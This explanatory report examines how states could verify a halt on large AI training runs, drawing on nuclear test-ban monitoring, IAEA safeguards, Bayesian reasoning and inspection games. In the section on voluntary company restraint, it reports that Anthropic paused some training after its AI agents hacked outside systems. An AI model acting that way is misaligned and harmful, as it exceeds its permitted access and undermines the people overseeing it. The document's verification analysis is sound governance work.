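# Verifying that no large AI training run took place, with lessons from nuclear test-ban monitoring

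## What would a halt to large AI training forbid, and why compare it with the nuclear test ban?

A training halt is an agreement between states that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computing. Some researchers have proposed one, and others, including people who run AI companies, want a weaker agreement that would only slow development. Both groups fear that AI systems will soon become more capable than their developers can control. A state that signed such an agreement would want evidence that its rivals were doing no forbidden training anywhere, at any time. A nuclear test ban also requires evidence that something did not happen. Since the 1950s scientists have worked on how to establish that no country has secretly set off a nuclear explosion, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) relies on their work.

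### Training, inference and FLOP

The AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are made up of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. A developer starts with random weights and feeds in text. A computer measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, then adjusts every weight slightly to make the next prediction a little better. Training repeats this process over trillions of words. A training run is the whole computation that creates a model or substantially improves an existing one.

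Inference is running a finished model to get answers or work from it. A chatbot uses inference to produce each reply, and an AI agent uses it for each step in writing software. Unlike training, inference uses the model's weights without changing them. Both mostly run on the same AI chips, which are processors built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so a single H100 would have needed 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 127 years. Developers cut the time to weeks or months by linking thousands of chips in a data center. The need for so many costly, specialized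 chips is the main reason people think outsiders could check a limit on training.

### What the proposals would forbid and permit

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They published it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. By artificial superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want to postpone superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

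Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a set size, requires approval and monitoring for mid-sized runs, and leaves small runs alone. The proposed threshold for the ban is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which DeepSeek-R1's training exceeded. People could keep using existing AI models. The coalition would find the world's AI chips, move them into monitored facilities, track new chips from the factory, and check how they are used, starting with whether they are running training or inference.

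Under MIRI's version of a halt, data centers would therefore keep doing a great deal of lawful computing, and monitors would have to establish that no forbidden training was taking place among it. They could not simply check whether the buildings had shut down.

The draft also bans some research. Better algorithms let a developer get a more capable model out of the same number of FLOP, so a fixed limit on training size restricts capability less as research continues. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit work that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and other means to catch violations. This part of the proposal has much less to do with chips and is harder to compare with a nuclear test ban.

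They concede that the world would forgo useful AI, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that verification might leak secrets. They judge their plan technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but say the political will to adopt it does not exist. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 retains both judgments (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026).

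A second plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out that same month from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a long scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan centers on a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems design their own successors faster and faster. Ordinary life would still change greatly under the deal, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research, meaning work on the most capable models. Planned Obsolescence's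 *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) called it basically an arms control deal under which the two countries regulate frontier development together.

The two plans would require monitors to check different things. Under MIRI's central rule, they would check whether the number of operations in a training run exceeded a limit. Under a ban on runaway acceleration, they would have to determine how fast AI is improving and who or what is improving it, which they could not do by counting operations alone. A strict training halt is simpler to verify, which is a reason to study it first, even for someone who would prefer the looser deal.

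### Who wants a halt, and who doubts it

Many people with power over AI have asked for the ability to slow down, though few have asked for a halt. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules. Anthropic also warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (Pigman, 2026, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*).

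In late July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point, and quoted a policy specialist who had talked to many of them: "they don't want a pause." They wanted the tools for a pause, including verification, to be ready before anyone needed them.

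The company leaders went further on September 12. Within nine hours, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed its direction (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Neither promised to limit the size of training runs. Of the agreements that rival governments might reach, Amodei thought a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought common testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still.

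In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. Senator Bernie Sanders's position is closer to MIRI's. In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their companies were losing control of the technology (Senator Sanders's office, 2026). By September he was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

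The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, both rejected the idea. On September 14 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Forlini (2026) reported both refusals in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, and added that calls for a slowdown came across in China as an attempt to preserve the American lead. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) doubt that China's refusal is permanent. Singer expects it may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

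Another view is that the United States should pause only if China does, because a country that slows down alone lets its adversaries catch up. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, has pressed this argument. Amodei accepts part of it. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, since beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt far more than he does, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. People who disagree about much else in this debate agree that a pause would have to be mutual. If that is right, any halt would require verification, because neither government could rely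 on the other's promise alone.

No training halt is in force, and the agreements that governments and companies reached in autumn 2026 deal with other things. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact. Basu (2026) summed it up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". China and the United States agreed that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

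Individual companies have held back voluntarily. Anthropic paused some of its training after its AI agents hacked outside systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It later delayed its next flagship model by six weeks, to January 2027, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But a foreign government would have only the company's announcement, and no way to check what its chips did in those six weeks.

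### The test-ban treaty

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, by anyone and anywhere, whatever their size or purpose. A 1963 treaty had banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The CTBT also provides for a worldwide network of monitoring stations and for inspections at the site of a suspected test. The CTBTO, based in Vienna, runs the network and prepares the inspections.

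By February 2026, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it (CTBTO, 2026). It is still not in force because all 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The nine states include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The stations already send data to Vienna every day, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

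The treaty's half-finished state helps show the difference between monitoring and verification, which people often confuse. Monitoring is the collection of signals such as ground tremors, sound waves and traces of radioactive gas. Verification is the judgment, from those signals and any other available evidence, of whether a state has kept its promise. On June 22, 2020, the CTBTO's stations recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, in western China. The tremors were far below the size at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion. Robert Floyd, the head of the organization, said in February 2026 that from its data alone "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with ...". Monitoring had worked, because the stations detected and located the tremors, but verification could not be completed. Floyd noted that the treaty provides ways to settle such a dispute, but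 states can use them only once it enters into force.

The same distinction between monitoring and verification applies to a training halt. A meter can monitor a data center's electricity use, but verifying that the data center trained no forbidden model takes a great deal of further reasoning.

### Why a test ban and not a limit on warheads

In September, Amodei cited the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles as a precedent. The analogy makes political sense, because both sides gave something up and kept their deterrent, but it is less helpful for verification. Under a limit on missiles or warheads, each side declares what it has and where, and inspectors visit the declared sites to count the weapons, so much of the evidence is physical objects in front of them. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, worked this way.

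If every state complies with a nuclear test ban, monitors detect no explosions, and they have to show that none took place and that their instruments didn't miss one. A halt to large AI training raises the same problem because it forbids training runs that could take place in any building with enough chips and power. In one example from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026), a state might one day have to prove that a set of chips is "only being used for inference and not training". The difficult part is proving that the chips are not being used for training. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds equipment for such checks, so it has an interest in the subject, but the nuclear precedents it cites are apt. They are Project Vela, the American research program on detecting nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and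 Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites.

The contrast with warhead limits is only partial, because verifying those limits also means checking that no side has hidden warheads it never declared. MIRI's plan to locate and track every AI chip looks more like an inventory of weapons than like listening for explosions. Verifying a training halt would probably borrow methods from both kinds of treaty. Mauricio Baker made an early and broad comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which draws on three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control had managed before. That preparation would be substantial and would include developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

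The two cases also differ. A nuclear explosion is instantaneous and shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away, whereas a training run lasts for weeks or months and leaves its most direct traces in and around the data center. Test-ban monitors must distinguish explosions from earthquakes and mine blasts, while monitors of a halt would have to distinguish training from lawful work on the same chips. A given number of FLOP can produce increasingly capable models as time passes, but the force of an explosion with a given energy doesn't change. Governments have always been the ones to conduct nuclear tests, while private companies own most AI chips and guard information about what runs on them. The science of test-ban monitoring is about seventy years old, whereas Singer, writing in September 2026, called the science of AI verification "nascent".

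## How can evidence show that something did not happen?

A lack of detections is evidence that a state complied only if the monitors would probably have detected a violation. A blank record from a working seismometer is evidence that nobody set off a bomb, because the instrument would probably have picked up the explosion. An unplugged seismometer produces the same blank record whether or not a bomb went off, so its record is not evidence of compliance.

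Downey makes the same point with unicorns in *Absence of Evidence*. He gives a 99% chance that people would have found unicorns by now if they existed. Finding none is then only 1% likely if unicorns exist and certain if they don't, so it is strong evidence against them. If people had explored only one small island, finding none would be almost no evidence.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Three probabilities determine how far a monitoring result should change an observer's mind. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that monitors raise an alarm if a violation took place. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that they raise one although the state complied. The prior probability, *p*, is the chance of a violation that the observer would have given before seeing the result, judging by such things as the state's motives and its record. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability,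 combines the three:

P(violation, given silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

P(violation, given an alarm) = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Each fraction divides the probability that a violation took place and monitors got that result by the total probability of that result, with or without a violation.

The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose the prior chance of a violation is 10%, monitors have a 90% chance of catching one, and the false-alarm rate is 2%. In 1,000 such cases, the results would on average be:

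| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliance | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Monitors raise no alarm in 892 of 1,000 cases. Of those 892, 10 are violations, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to about 1.1%. Monitors raise an alarm in the other 108 cases, and 90 of those are violations, so an alarm raises the chance to about 83%.

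The value of an alarm depends heavily on the prior. If the prior is 1% and nothing else changes, an alarm raises the chance of a violation only to about 31%, because compliant cases are so common that even a 2% false-alarm rate among them produces more alarms than the violations do.

Silence loses most of its value as evidence if the state can hide a violation. Suppose concealment cuts the detection probability from 90% to 30%. With the original 10% prior, silence then leaves about a 7.4% chance of a violation, not much better than having no monitors. If concealment cut detection to 2%, the same as the false-alarm rate, silence would leave the chance at exactly 10%.

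Two governments can also draw different conclusions from the same failure to detect a violation. With the original monitors, an observer who initially put the chance of a violation at 50% would lower it to about 9%, eight times the final figure for an observer who started at 10%. Better monitoring narrows that gap but cannot close it.

### Combining several channels

Monitors rarely depend on one source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several that could reveal undeclared AI computing, including records from companies that supply data centers, checks of building designs for hidden rooms, and news reports or social media posts about construction. Monitors using any one of these would miss some violations, but they might catch them with another.

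If two channels each miss half of all violations, together they miss a quarter only if their misses are independent, meaning that one channel is no more and no less likely than usual to miss a violation the other has missed. If both channels miss the same violations, together they still miss half, and the second channel adds nothing. With a 10% prior, and ignoring false alarms, silence from both channels would lower the chance of a violation to 2.7% if the misses were independent, but only to 5.3% if they coincided.

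Different channels are likely to miss the same activity, because a state that wants to hide something tries to hide it from everyone. A government able to keep suppliers quiet can probably keep local newspapers quiet too. Channels are most useful together when they fail for different reasons. For example, a search for large secret sites works less well if a developer splits the computing among small groups of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblowers and records tracking each chip from owner to owner could still work then.

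Adding channels also raises the false-alarm rate. If two independent channels each have a 2% false-alarm rate, and an alarm from either counts, the combined rate is nearly 4%.

### Why proving a negative is harder

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, studies which AI agreements states could check on one another and briefly explains why negative claims are harder to prove. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as the established way to prove that it has a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. Showing that it lacks a capability is much harder. It can credibly describe what one research team does, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. It can publish its laws against forbidden work and still have trouble showing that it is not secretly overriding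 them.

Harack and colleagues find three ways verifiers deal with this. One is to build the process around declarations. When a state lists its sites, equipment and activities, it replaces a vague denial with a limited number of concrete claims that inspectors can check. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that a declaration for AI might be an itemized list of the chips and other hardware in each data center, modeled on the lists of nuclear material that states submit. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it.

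A list of declared sites can omit some by mistake or on purpose, so verifiers also search for omissions and inconsistencies. These searches deter cheating as well as detect it. In terms of Bayes' rule, they raise the probability of detecting undeclared activity, which may be close to zero if verifiers check only declared sites.

The third method is to account for an input whose total quantity is known. Training needs chips, so the more of the world's chips verifiers find doing permitted work, the fewer are left for forbidden work. This is the most promising of the three methods for verifying a training halt, because it limits how large a hidden violation could be even when verifiers don't know where to look. However, it requires knowing how many chips exist, and Harack and colleagues warn that a state might make chips in secret. They add that money and skilled people committed to known factories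 are not available for secret ones, so analysts could still estimate roughly how many chips they might be missing.

### When the other side chooses how to cheat

A government decides whether and how to cheat partly based on what it thinks monitors will notice, so the chance of a violation is not fixed, as the worked example assumed. If the government has several ways to hide a training run, it will presumably pick the one that monitors are least likely to detect. The estimate should therefore use the probability of detecting that method, because an average over all methods would overstate the chance of detection.

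Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections. *Inspection games* (2002), a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, starts from an ordinary statistical test, which becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, inspectors need to check only one passenger in twenty for fare dodging to bring no profit on average.

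His model of an arms control treaty rests on the same calculation. Let a state gain *G* if it cheats unnoticed and lose *L* if inspectors catch it, compared with complying. Cheating then brings an average return of (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*, which is negative whenever

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

To deter a violation, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching it if the gain and the loss are equal, and better than 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. A government that expected a secret training run to give it a decisive advantage would put *G* very high, and deterring it would take either excellent monitoring or a severe penalty.

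In the next version of the model, each false alarm harms both sides, and inspectors may choose not to inspect at all. Permanent compliance is then unstable. If inspectors were sure that the state was complying, inspecting would bring them only the harm from false alarms, so they would stop, and the state would then gain by cheating. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the state cheats some of the time. It cheats more often if false alarms are more frequent or do more harm to the inspectors.

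Avenhaus finds a solution, which game theorists call inspector leadership. The inspectors commit publicly and credibly to inspecting every time, and they announce in advance the false-alarm rate they will accept. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but produces more false alarms, so they choose the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state no longer gains by cheating. In the resulting equilibrium, the state complies. Test-ban monitors already do part of this, since their stations send data every day whether or not anyone suspects a test.

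Nobody knows the real values of *G* and *L*, and governments do not always calculate so rationally. Avenhaus offers the arms control model as a source of insight, though he thinks the one for ticket inspectors can be used to give practical advice. Combined with Bayes' rule, the arms control model implies that if good monitoring deters cheating, a larger share of alarms will be false, because the prior chance of a violation is lower. Monitors under a successful agreement might therefore spend much of their time investigating innocent states.

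### How nuclear inspectors conclude that a state is hiding nothing

Every year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to reach conclusions about what whole countries have not done. Its inspectors apply "safeguards", which are checks that states without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on material and facilities that states had declared. *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, lists four parameters they used: how much missing material matters, how soon the loss should be noticed, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977, an advisory group proposed values as planning guidelines, not requirements (*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

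The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. Inspectors at a declared facility aim to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity or more during the accounting period, not to account for every gram.

Undeclared nuclear material and facilities were then discovered in Iraq. Nobody faulted the checks on what Iraq had declared, but those checks did not cover what it had left out. In its statement for 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency admitted that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection by the Agency", particularly at undeclared sites. In 1997 its board approved a model for an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

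Analysts now work out every technically plausible route to one significant quantity for each state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the state's nuclear material. They do this without guessing whether the government intends to take any of these routes. Hibbs and colleagues describe one that combines declared facilities, such as a research reactor, with secret ones. Inspectors then try to detect each step, for instance by taking environmental samples at research sites and reading what the state's scientists publish. A cheating state has to complete every step undetected. As another illustration, if inspectors had an even chance of noticing each of four steps, and those chances were independent, the state would succeed about one time in sixteen.

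A group of agency staff assigned to the state combines the results. As Krawec explains, the agency compares what the state reports with what inspectors find and what it learns from other sources, including the press and other governments. The staff must also deal with anomalies and unanswered questions. Senior officials review the group's judgment before the director general reports to the board.

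The strongest result is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful use. The IAEA can draw it only for states that have both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force. According to the agency's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, its staff must first complete their evaluation and find "no indication" that the state diverted declared material, secretly produced material at declared sites, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere. If they are still evaluating whether anything is undeclared, their conclusion covers only the declared material. According to June 2026 figures in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still working toward it for 63 others.

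In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, because Iran was not cooperating. The agency was right not to treat the lack of bad news as reassuring, since inspectors without access, like an unplugged seismometer, detect nothing whether or not something happened.

When inspectors find no sign of a violation, their confidence that none occurred should depend on how likely they were to detect one. For declared nuclear facilities, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has criteria that express this likelihood as the probability of detecting a diversion of nuclear material within a set time. Hibbs and colleagues write that it would be useful to know more about how the agency measures its performance in looking for undeclared activity. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The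 Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) promises only "credible assurance", on the ground that absolute assurance is impossible.

Evidence can also arrive very late. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear program until the early 2000s, as Reuters reported in *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). A finding twenty years late would be of little use against a training run that takes a few months.

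### Nothing larger than X, with probability Y

Monitors can almost never rule out violations of every size. The safeguards goal for declared facilities suggests a more modest claim, that if a violation of size X or larger had taken place where and when monitors were watching, they would have detected it with probability Y. X could be 8 kilograms of plutonium, the force of an explosion or the number of FLOP in a training run.

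The chance of detecting a violation depends on its size, so a claim about either means little without the other. The same monitors might be almost certain to notice a very large violation but have only an even chance of noticing one a tenth as big.

Y is different from the probability that the state complied. In the worked example Y was 90%, but after a period of silence the probability of compliance was almost 99% for the observer with the 10% prior and about 91% for the observer with the 50% prior. Monitors can estimate Y from their instruments and tests, and publish it. The probability of compliance also depends on how much each government initially distrusted the other. Each government then has to make a political decision about how much remaining doubt it can accept.

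Seismologists can say, with a stated level of confidence, that no explosion above a certain size took place. One of their methods, threshold monitoring, does this continuously for a chosen place. For AI chips, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) offers a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden, since comparing production with known owners leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Attaching a confidence level to that limit is harder, because it depends partly on what intelligence agencies can find, and little of that is public.

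## How small a nuclear explosion can monitors rule out?

Since February 2026 the CTBTO has officially said that its network can detect a nuclear explosion anywhere on Earth that releases at least as much energy as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. At a few sites with sensitive stations nearby, seismologists can rule out explosions many times smaller. They can also calculate how large an explosion they might have missed at any given moment.

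### The monitoring network

The International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. On February 6, CTBTO (2026) reported that 307 of these 337 facilities had been certified and were operating. A station in Antarctica followed on October 5. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that engineers took about eight tons of instruments and supplies there by sea, including the batteries that keep the station running on solar power. Each station must be online at least 98% of the time.

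The network uses four technologies, partly because a bomb could go off underground, under water or in the air. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground and are the main means of detecting underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) put their detection threshold for underwater explosions at 10 tonnes or less worldwide. Infrasound stations pick up sound too low for people to hear, which helps detect explosions in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

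The seismic network will have 170 stations. According to Physics Today's *A new era of nuclear test verification*, 50 primary stations send data to Vienna continuously and make the first detection, and 120 auxiliary stations help analysts refine the event's time and place. Some stations are arrays, groups of seismometers a short distance apart. A computer shifts their records slightly in time and adds them, so that waves from one chosen direction reinforce each other while much of the noise cancels out.

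### Magnitude and yield

Seismologists express the size of a tremor as a magnitude. The magnitude that test-ban monitors use most, written m<sub>b</sub>, is based on waves that travel through the Earth's interior, with a correction for the distance they have travelled. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional unit means ten times as much ground motion at the same distance.

The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, usually given in kilotons, or thousands of tonnes, of TNT. The National Research Council used two formulas to relate magnitude to the yield *Y* in kilotons:

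m<sub>b</sub> = 4.45 + log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

m<sub>b</sub> = 4.05 + log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

The first is for regions where seismic waves travel well and the second for regions where they weaken faster. Both assume an explosion in hard rock, with the device in close contact with the rock around it. They give these approximate yields:

| Magnitude | Yield where waves travel well | Yield where they weaken faster |
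|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 350 tonnes | 890 tonnes |
| 3.5 | 110 tonnes | 280 tonnes |
| 3.0 | 35 tonnes | 89 tonnes |
| 2.5 | 11 tonnes | 28 tonnes |

Explosions of the same seismic magnitude can have yields that differ by a factor of 2.5, and softer rock or deliberate muffling can widen that range. Seismologists prefer to state their detection limits as magnitudes, which they measure directly, and convert them to yields in a second step.

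### From one kiloton to 500 tonnes

The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton. By 2012 most of the seismic stations were running, and the National Research Council found that their detection threshold was "well below 1 kt worldwide". For Asia, Europe and North Africa, it calculated that the primary stations operating in late 2007 had on average a 90% chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.4. That magnitude corresponds to an explosion of 90 tonnes where seismic waves travel well and 220 tonnes where they do not.

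The CTBTO's figure of 500 tonnes is higher than either of these, although the network has grown since 2007. Part of the gap may be because the figures measure different things. The council calculated when at least three stations would detect a tremor, averaged over a large and well-monitored part of the world. The CTBTO's figure applies to the whole planet, and in a second statement that February the CTBTO described it as the level for "identifying events consistent with nuclear test explosions", which requires more than detecting a tremor.

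In the council's calculation, the chance of detection falls gradually, from 90% at 90 tonnes to 10% at 35 tonnes. A government that had to avoid getting caught would need to stay well below the published threshold, so the network restricts such a government more than the threshold suggests.

The threshold also varies from place to place, mainly with the distance to good stations. Frode Ringdal and Tormod Kvaerna of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute, mapped the limits for northern Europe in *Continuous Seismic Threshold Monitoring* (1992), using three arrays in Norway and Finland. They could rule out events above magnitude 0.5 within about 300 km of an array, but in parts of the Norwegian and Barents seas the limit was between 2.0 and 2.5. NORSAR (1993) put the limit at about 3.5 for China's test site at Lop Nor, which is much farther from the European arrays.

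Wind, traffic and machinery also shake the ground, which makes small signals harder to detect. In February 1992 the detection limit at ARCESS, an array in northern Norway, was around magnitude 2.0 in calm conditions but approached 2.5 during storms. At FINESA in Finland, the limit was 0.2 to 0.4 units higher on workdays than at weekends. *Near real-time monitoring of the IMS event detection capability* (Kvaerna, 2019) lists other causes of reduced detection capability, including large earthquakes, station failures, lost communications and faults in data processing. A detection limit calculated from average conditions can therefore be badly wrong at a particular hour.

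### How threshold monitoring works

In ordinary seismic monitoring, a computer searches for waves that stand out from the noise at several stations, and analysts then try to locate the source. If nothing stands out, the procedure does not record whether the noise was low enough for a small explosion to have been detected. Ringdal and Kvaerna (1989), in *Continuous monitoring of seismic event detection capability*, calculated how large an explosion the noise could have concealed.

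Suppose that someone had set off an explosion at a known test site at exactly noon. Its waves would have reached each station at a predictable time. From Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic, the first waves take 148 seconds to reach ARCESS and 284 seconds to reach NORESS, an array in southern Norway. The computer measures how strongly the ground was moving at each station when the waves should have arrived. It aims each array at the site and keeps only the frequencies at which explosions there should be easiest to see. It then converts the motion into a magnitude:

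*a<sub>i</sub>* = log<sub>10</sub> *S<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>*

Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the motion at station *i*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* corrects for how much the waves weaken on their way from the site. Seismologists get the best value of *b<sub>i</sub>* from earlier explosions at the same site. The result, *a<sub>i</sub>*, is the magnitude of an explosion that would typically produce as much motion as the station recorded. If the station recorded only noise, an explosion much larger than *a<sub>i</sub>* probably did not happen.

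It is only "probably" because an explosion looks a little stronger at some stations than at others. Ringdal and Kvaerna assumed that the magnitudes measured at individual stations follow a normal distribution around the true magnitude *m*, with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 for a small target area. The chance that an explosion of magnitude *m* would have produced more motion than station *i* recorded is then Φ((*m* − *a<sub>i</sub>*)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For at least one of *N* stations, the chance is

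*g*(*m*) = 1 − ∏ [1 − Φ((*m* − *a<sub>i</sub>*)/σ)]

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all *N* stations. The upper limit at 90% confidence is the magnitude for which *g*(*m*) = 0.90. Repeating the calculation for each successive moment gives a continuous line, called the threshold trace. Multiplying the terms is valid only if the scatter at one station is independent of the scatter at the others.

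Monitoring with several stations lowers the limit. In an illustrative case where a single station has noise equivalent to magnitude 2.5, the limit is about 2.76. With three such stations it falls to 2.52, because an explosion of a given size would have to look weak at all three to stay hidden. If a nearby quarry blast then raises the noise at one station to 3.5, the other two still keep the limit at about 2.60.

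A large distant earthquake raises the limit more because its waves sweep across the whole network. If they raised the noise at all three stations to 3.5 at once, the limit would go up by one unit, to 3.52. Ringdal and Kvaerna found that the limit rose by about that much across northern Europe after a magnitude 5.4 earthquake near the Kermadec Islands in the South Pacific. A limit calculated in this way shows when monitoring is poor as well as where, so analysts know which minutes to examine more closely. For example, they can look at higher frequencies, where waves from a distant earthquake have relatively little energy but waves from an explosion at Novaya Zemlya would still have plenty.

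To detect an event, analysts need signals that clearly exceed the noise, usually at three or more stations so that they can locate it. To set the limit, they need only show that an explosion of that size would probably have produced more motion than at least one station recorded. The limit can therefore be much lower than the detection threshold, but analysts cannot tell from a peak in the trace whether an explosion, an earthquake or a broken station caused it. Ringdal and Kvaerna presented the method as a supplement to ordinary detection.

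### Three years of watching Novaya Zemlya

NORSAR first tried the method on the northern Novaya Zemlya site from October 24 to 30, 1990, using three arrays (ARCESS, FINESA and NORESS) 1,100 to 2,280 km away. Kvaerna and Ringdal (1990), in *Continuous threshold monitoring of the Novaya Zemlya test site*, reported that the limit stayed below magnitude 2.5 more than 99% of the time. It exceeded 2.5 in 34 peaks lasting 43 minutes altogether. One peak came from a Soviet nuclear test of magnitude 5.7 on the first day, which raised the limit to 5.64. The others matched earthquakes and explosions elsewhere, including a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in the Hindu Kush that raised the limit to 3.8.

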